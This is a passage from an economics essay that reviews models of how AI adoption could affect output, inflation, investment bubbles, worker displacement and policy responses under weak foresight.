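Expectations can change the direction of an economic effect as well as its size. *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation* (Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) examines this with a model of many industries in which AI permanently raises each one's productivity by a different amount.

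When households and companies fully anticipate the gains, inflation rises immediately. Households spend more because they expect to be richer, and companies invest to prepare, so demand grows before the economy can produce much more. When nobody anticipates the gains, inflation falls at first because production grows faster than spending. Moderate inflation follows as incomes and demand catch up. A central bank that understood the technology but misjudged what people expected could therefore raise interest rates when it should have cut them.

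Neither case fits the present very well. AI companies are investing heavily in future capacity, but there is little evidence that households are spending more because they expect to be richer. A mixture of the two cases would raise the prices of chips, electricity and construction early and leave other prices unchanged for longer. *Artificial intelligence, labour markets and inflation* (2024), a policy brief by Aldasoro and colleagues, adds that demand also depends on how quickly displaced workers find new jobs, which is another reason spending might lag behind production.

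Aoki and colleagues tested whether workers connect AI with inflation. In their experiment, Japanese workers who came to expect more job replacement also expected higher inflation, apparently because they expected companies to invest more. The average effect among American workers was not significant. Some people may therefore expect AI to change the economy a great deal without changing their price forecasts.

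### A slump that better forecasts would not prevent

Some harmful outcomes do not depend on anyone being wrong. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, describe an economy in which the richest tenth own all the capital and everyone else works. Workers cannot save or borrow, so they spend all their pay. AI arrives unexpectedly and lets capital take over some tasks. From then on, everyone has perfect foresight.

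Suppose output is 100, of which workers receive 60 and the owners of capital 40. Workers spend all their income, so the owners must buy the other 40, for consumption or investment. Automation then raises the owners' share of income from 40 to 43 percent. If the central bank holds the inflation-adjusted interest rate fixed, Fornaro and Wolf show that the owners' purchases stay at 40. Those purchases must now equal 43 percent of output, so output falls to 40/0.43, or 93. Workers' income falls from 60 to 53. With enough demand and new capital, the same technology could have raised output by 10 percent.

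Each company gains by automating, but it ignores that its former workers were other companies' customers. Workers cannot save, so only companies' forecasts matter here. Companies foresee weak sales, so they invest no more than before, even though they now have more uses for capital. If they thought only one step ahead, they would expect sales to hold up and would want 7.5 percent more capital. Buying it would soften the start of the slump but leave them with more capital than their sales justified.

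The result depends heavily on the central bank doing nothing. If it keeps everyone employed by adjusting interest rates, the economy booms, and workers lose at first but eventually end up better off than before. Fornaro and Wolf chose their numbers for illustration and do not predict a slump. Even with full employment, the central bank has two problems. Automation reduces the demand for workers, so wages have to fall relative to prices for a time. Employers rarely cut pay, so prices rise instead. Later, weak spending by workers may require interest rates below zero, which central banks can hardly set.

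The early rise in prices also casts doubt on Aldasoro and colleagues' result that unanticipated AI lowers inflation. AI is a surprise in Fornaro and Wolf's model too, yet inflation rises at first. The difference is that Fornaro and Wolf treat AI as a replacement for workers, while Aldasoro and colleagues treat it as a general rise in productivity. Knowing that people were surprised is therefore not enough to tell which way prices will move.

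### Investors who stay wrong for long enough

Accurate forecasts can even leave an economy poorer. Caballero (2025), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, describes an economy that can settle at either a low or a high level of capital. Data centres do some of the work that people used to do, so for a while companies can add capital without lowering its return. More income goes to the owners of capital, who save more as they get richer and accept a lower return. Their saving is enough to sustain the capital stock only once it has passed a certain threshold; otherwise it shrinks back to its old level.

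If the economy starts with little capital, investors who value it correctly never pay enough to carry it past the threshold. In Caballero's model, however, they begin by believing that AI capital earns an extra return, x, which it does not. They revise this belief as evidence comes in, and it fades according to

x at time t = (x at the start)/(1 + ht)

where h is how fast they learn at the start. If h is 0.1, half of the optimism remains after ten years. If h is 0.5, half of it has gone after two.

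While the optimism lasts, investors bid up prices and companies build. If capital passes the threshold before investors learn they were too optimistic, prices still fall back, but the capital remains and wages stay higher permanently, although workers receive a smaller share of income. If investors learn sooner, prices crash and companies let the extra capital wear out. In both cases the owners bear the cost, because they paid for returns they did not receive.

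These investors weigh evidence by the ordinary rules of probability, but at each moment they set prices as though their current belief would never change. Investors who instead extrapolated from past prices would probably make the boom larger and the crash more abrupt, because their confidence would grow as prices rose and collapse when prices stopped rising.

Caballero does not estimate where the threshold lies, and his figures are illustrative, so the model cannot be used to predict whether the current boom will last. The threshold exists only because rich people save more as they get richer. If they did not, the economy would normally settle at the same amount of capital whatever investors believed along the way. AI equipment also wears out quickly, so companies must spend heavily just to keep what they have, which makes the threshold harder to reach. Wages in the model never fall below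 their starting level, even after a crash, but this is partly because everyone always has a job. The wage result is therefore not evidence against a slump of the kind that Fornaro and Wolf describe.

### More displaced workers than training places

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Fast to Adjust*, examines how the speed of AI adoption affects workers when the number of jobs it eventually replaces stays the same. Adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. At its peak, the share of all workers losing their jobs each year is

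(share of workers eventually displaced) × (speed of adoption)/4

Suppose AI eventually displaces 30 percent of workers. At a speed of 0.2, adoption takes about 22 years to go from 10 to 90 percent complete, and job losses peak at 1.5 percent of workers a year. At a speed of 0.8, it takes five and a half years, and job losses peak at 6 percent a year.

Retraining can move only a certain share of displaced workers into new jobs each year, so the rest have to wait. When the queue is long and pay in the remaining jobs is low, more of them give up work permanently. In one run of the model, 83.5 percent of the workforce end up employed after fast adoption and 91.5 percent after slow adoption. Wages end up about 15 percent below their starting level after fast adoption and 20 percent below it after slow adoption. They fall less after fast adoption because fewer people are left to compete for jobs,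 so the fast transition looks better if judged only by wages.

Nobody in Levy Yeyati's model retrains before losing a job. Displaced workers judge their chances by the current queue and wage, and companies count only their own gains from automating. If people looked further ahead, some would retrain early and shorten the queue at its peak. Others would expect the queue to clear and would wait instead of giving up. The model therefore probably overstates how many people would leave work for good, at least among those who can afford to wait.

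Its other assumptions also strengthen the case for slowing adoption. Workers who give up can never return, and wages do not benefit from the extra output from AI. Levy Yeyati acknowledges that leaving out that benefit exaggerates the case. The long-run damage is not implausible, though, since the switch to dialling left some older telephone operators out of work years later.

According to Levy Yeyati, the best speed of adoption is slower than the one companies choose, but it rises as retraining capacity grows. A government that invests enough in retraining can therefore let companies automate faster. It needs to invest before the queue for retraining peaks, since workers are most likely to give up when the queue is longest. Colleges that expand only after applications rise would be too late to help many of them.

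### Policies for people who do not look ahead

Policies that work by announcement are much less effective when people discount news about the distant future. In Guerreiro and colleagues' robot-tax model, the government promises less help for future routine workers so that young people will choose other careers. With m at 0.85, young people would give almost no weight to a promise about help in ten years' time and would respond mainly to the jobs and wages they can see.

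German households are indifferent to central banks' promises to keep interest rates low, which suggests that central banks face a similar problem. Under cognitive discounting, a promise about rates three years ahead has only 14 percent of the weight it would have under rational expectations. If automation pushed interest rates to zero, as it can in Fornaro and Wolf's model, such promises would be a weak substitute for further cuts.

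Fornaro and Wolf recommend employment subsidies or cuts in taxes on labour. These immediately lower the cost of hiring and raise workers' pay, so they do not depend on forecasts. In the example above, suppose the government taxed the owners of capital to return 3 percent of output to workers. The owners would receive 40 percent of income again, and output would recover to 100. The subsidy would also hold down inflation, because employers would pay less for labour.

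Formal notice of a layoff becomes more valuable, because people give a weight of 72 percent to a letter that arrives six months before a job ends, compared with 4 percent for a forecast five years ahead. Households with nothing to spare each month still depend more on insurance than on notice.

Suppose a scheme takes 30 a year from the household in the example for 5 years and then pays it 10 a year for 15. With perfect foresight, the household gains nothing, because it would have saved the same amount itself. The household that discounts the news gets to spend a steady 70 a year, instead of having its spending fall from 98.8 to 62.4. If an extra dollar is worth four times as much to it when its spending is half as high, the scheme is worth about 3 percent of its spending over the 20 years.

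The same household would probably vote against the scheme in year 1, when it would lose 30 a year to guard against a pay cut it hardly thinks about. A government may therefore find it easier to pay people when they lose their jobs, using taxes raised at that time. These payments also support demand, since households without savings spend most of the money.

Economists often object that generous benefits discourage people from saving. That cost is small if people would have saved very little anyway. Benefits can also discourage people from looking for work, as severance pay seems to have done in Sweden, and this problem remains even when people have weak foresight. A government with a limited budget might therefore require longer notice and reserve cash for households that have no other way to get by between jobs.

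The balance could change if AI displaces workers in several waves. People who have watched their colleagues receive payments will start to count on them, just as people who learn from past data come to expect higher wages after years of growth. Moll's third criterion requires a model to allow for this. An economist who measured how little people saved before the first wave and assumed they would save as little before the third would make the error Lucas warned about in 1976.
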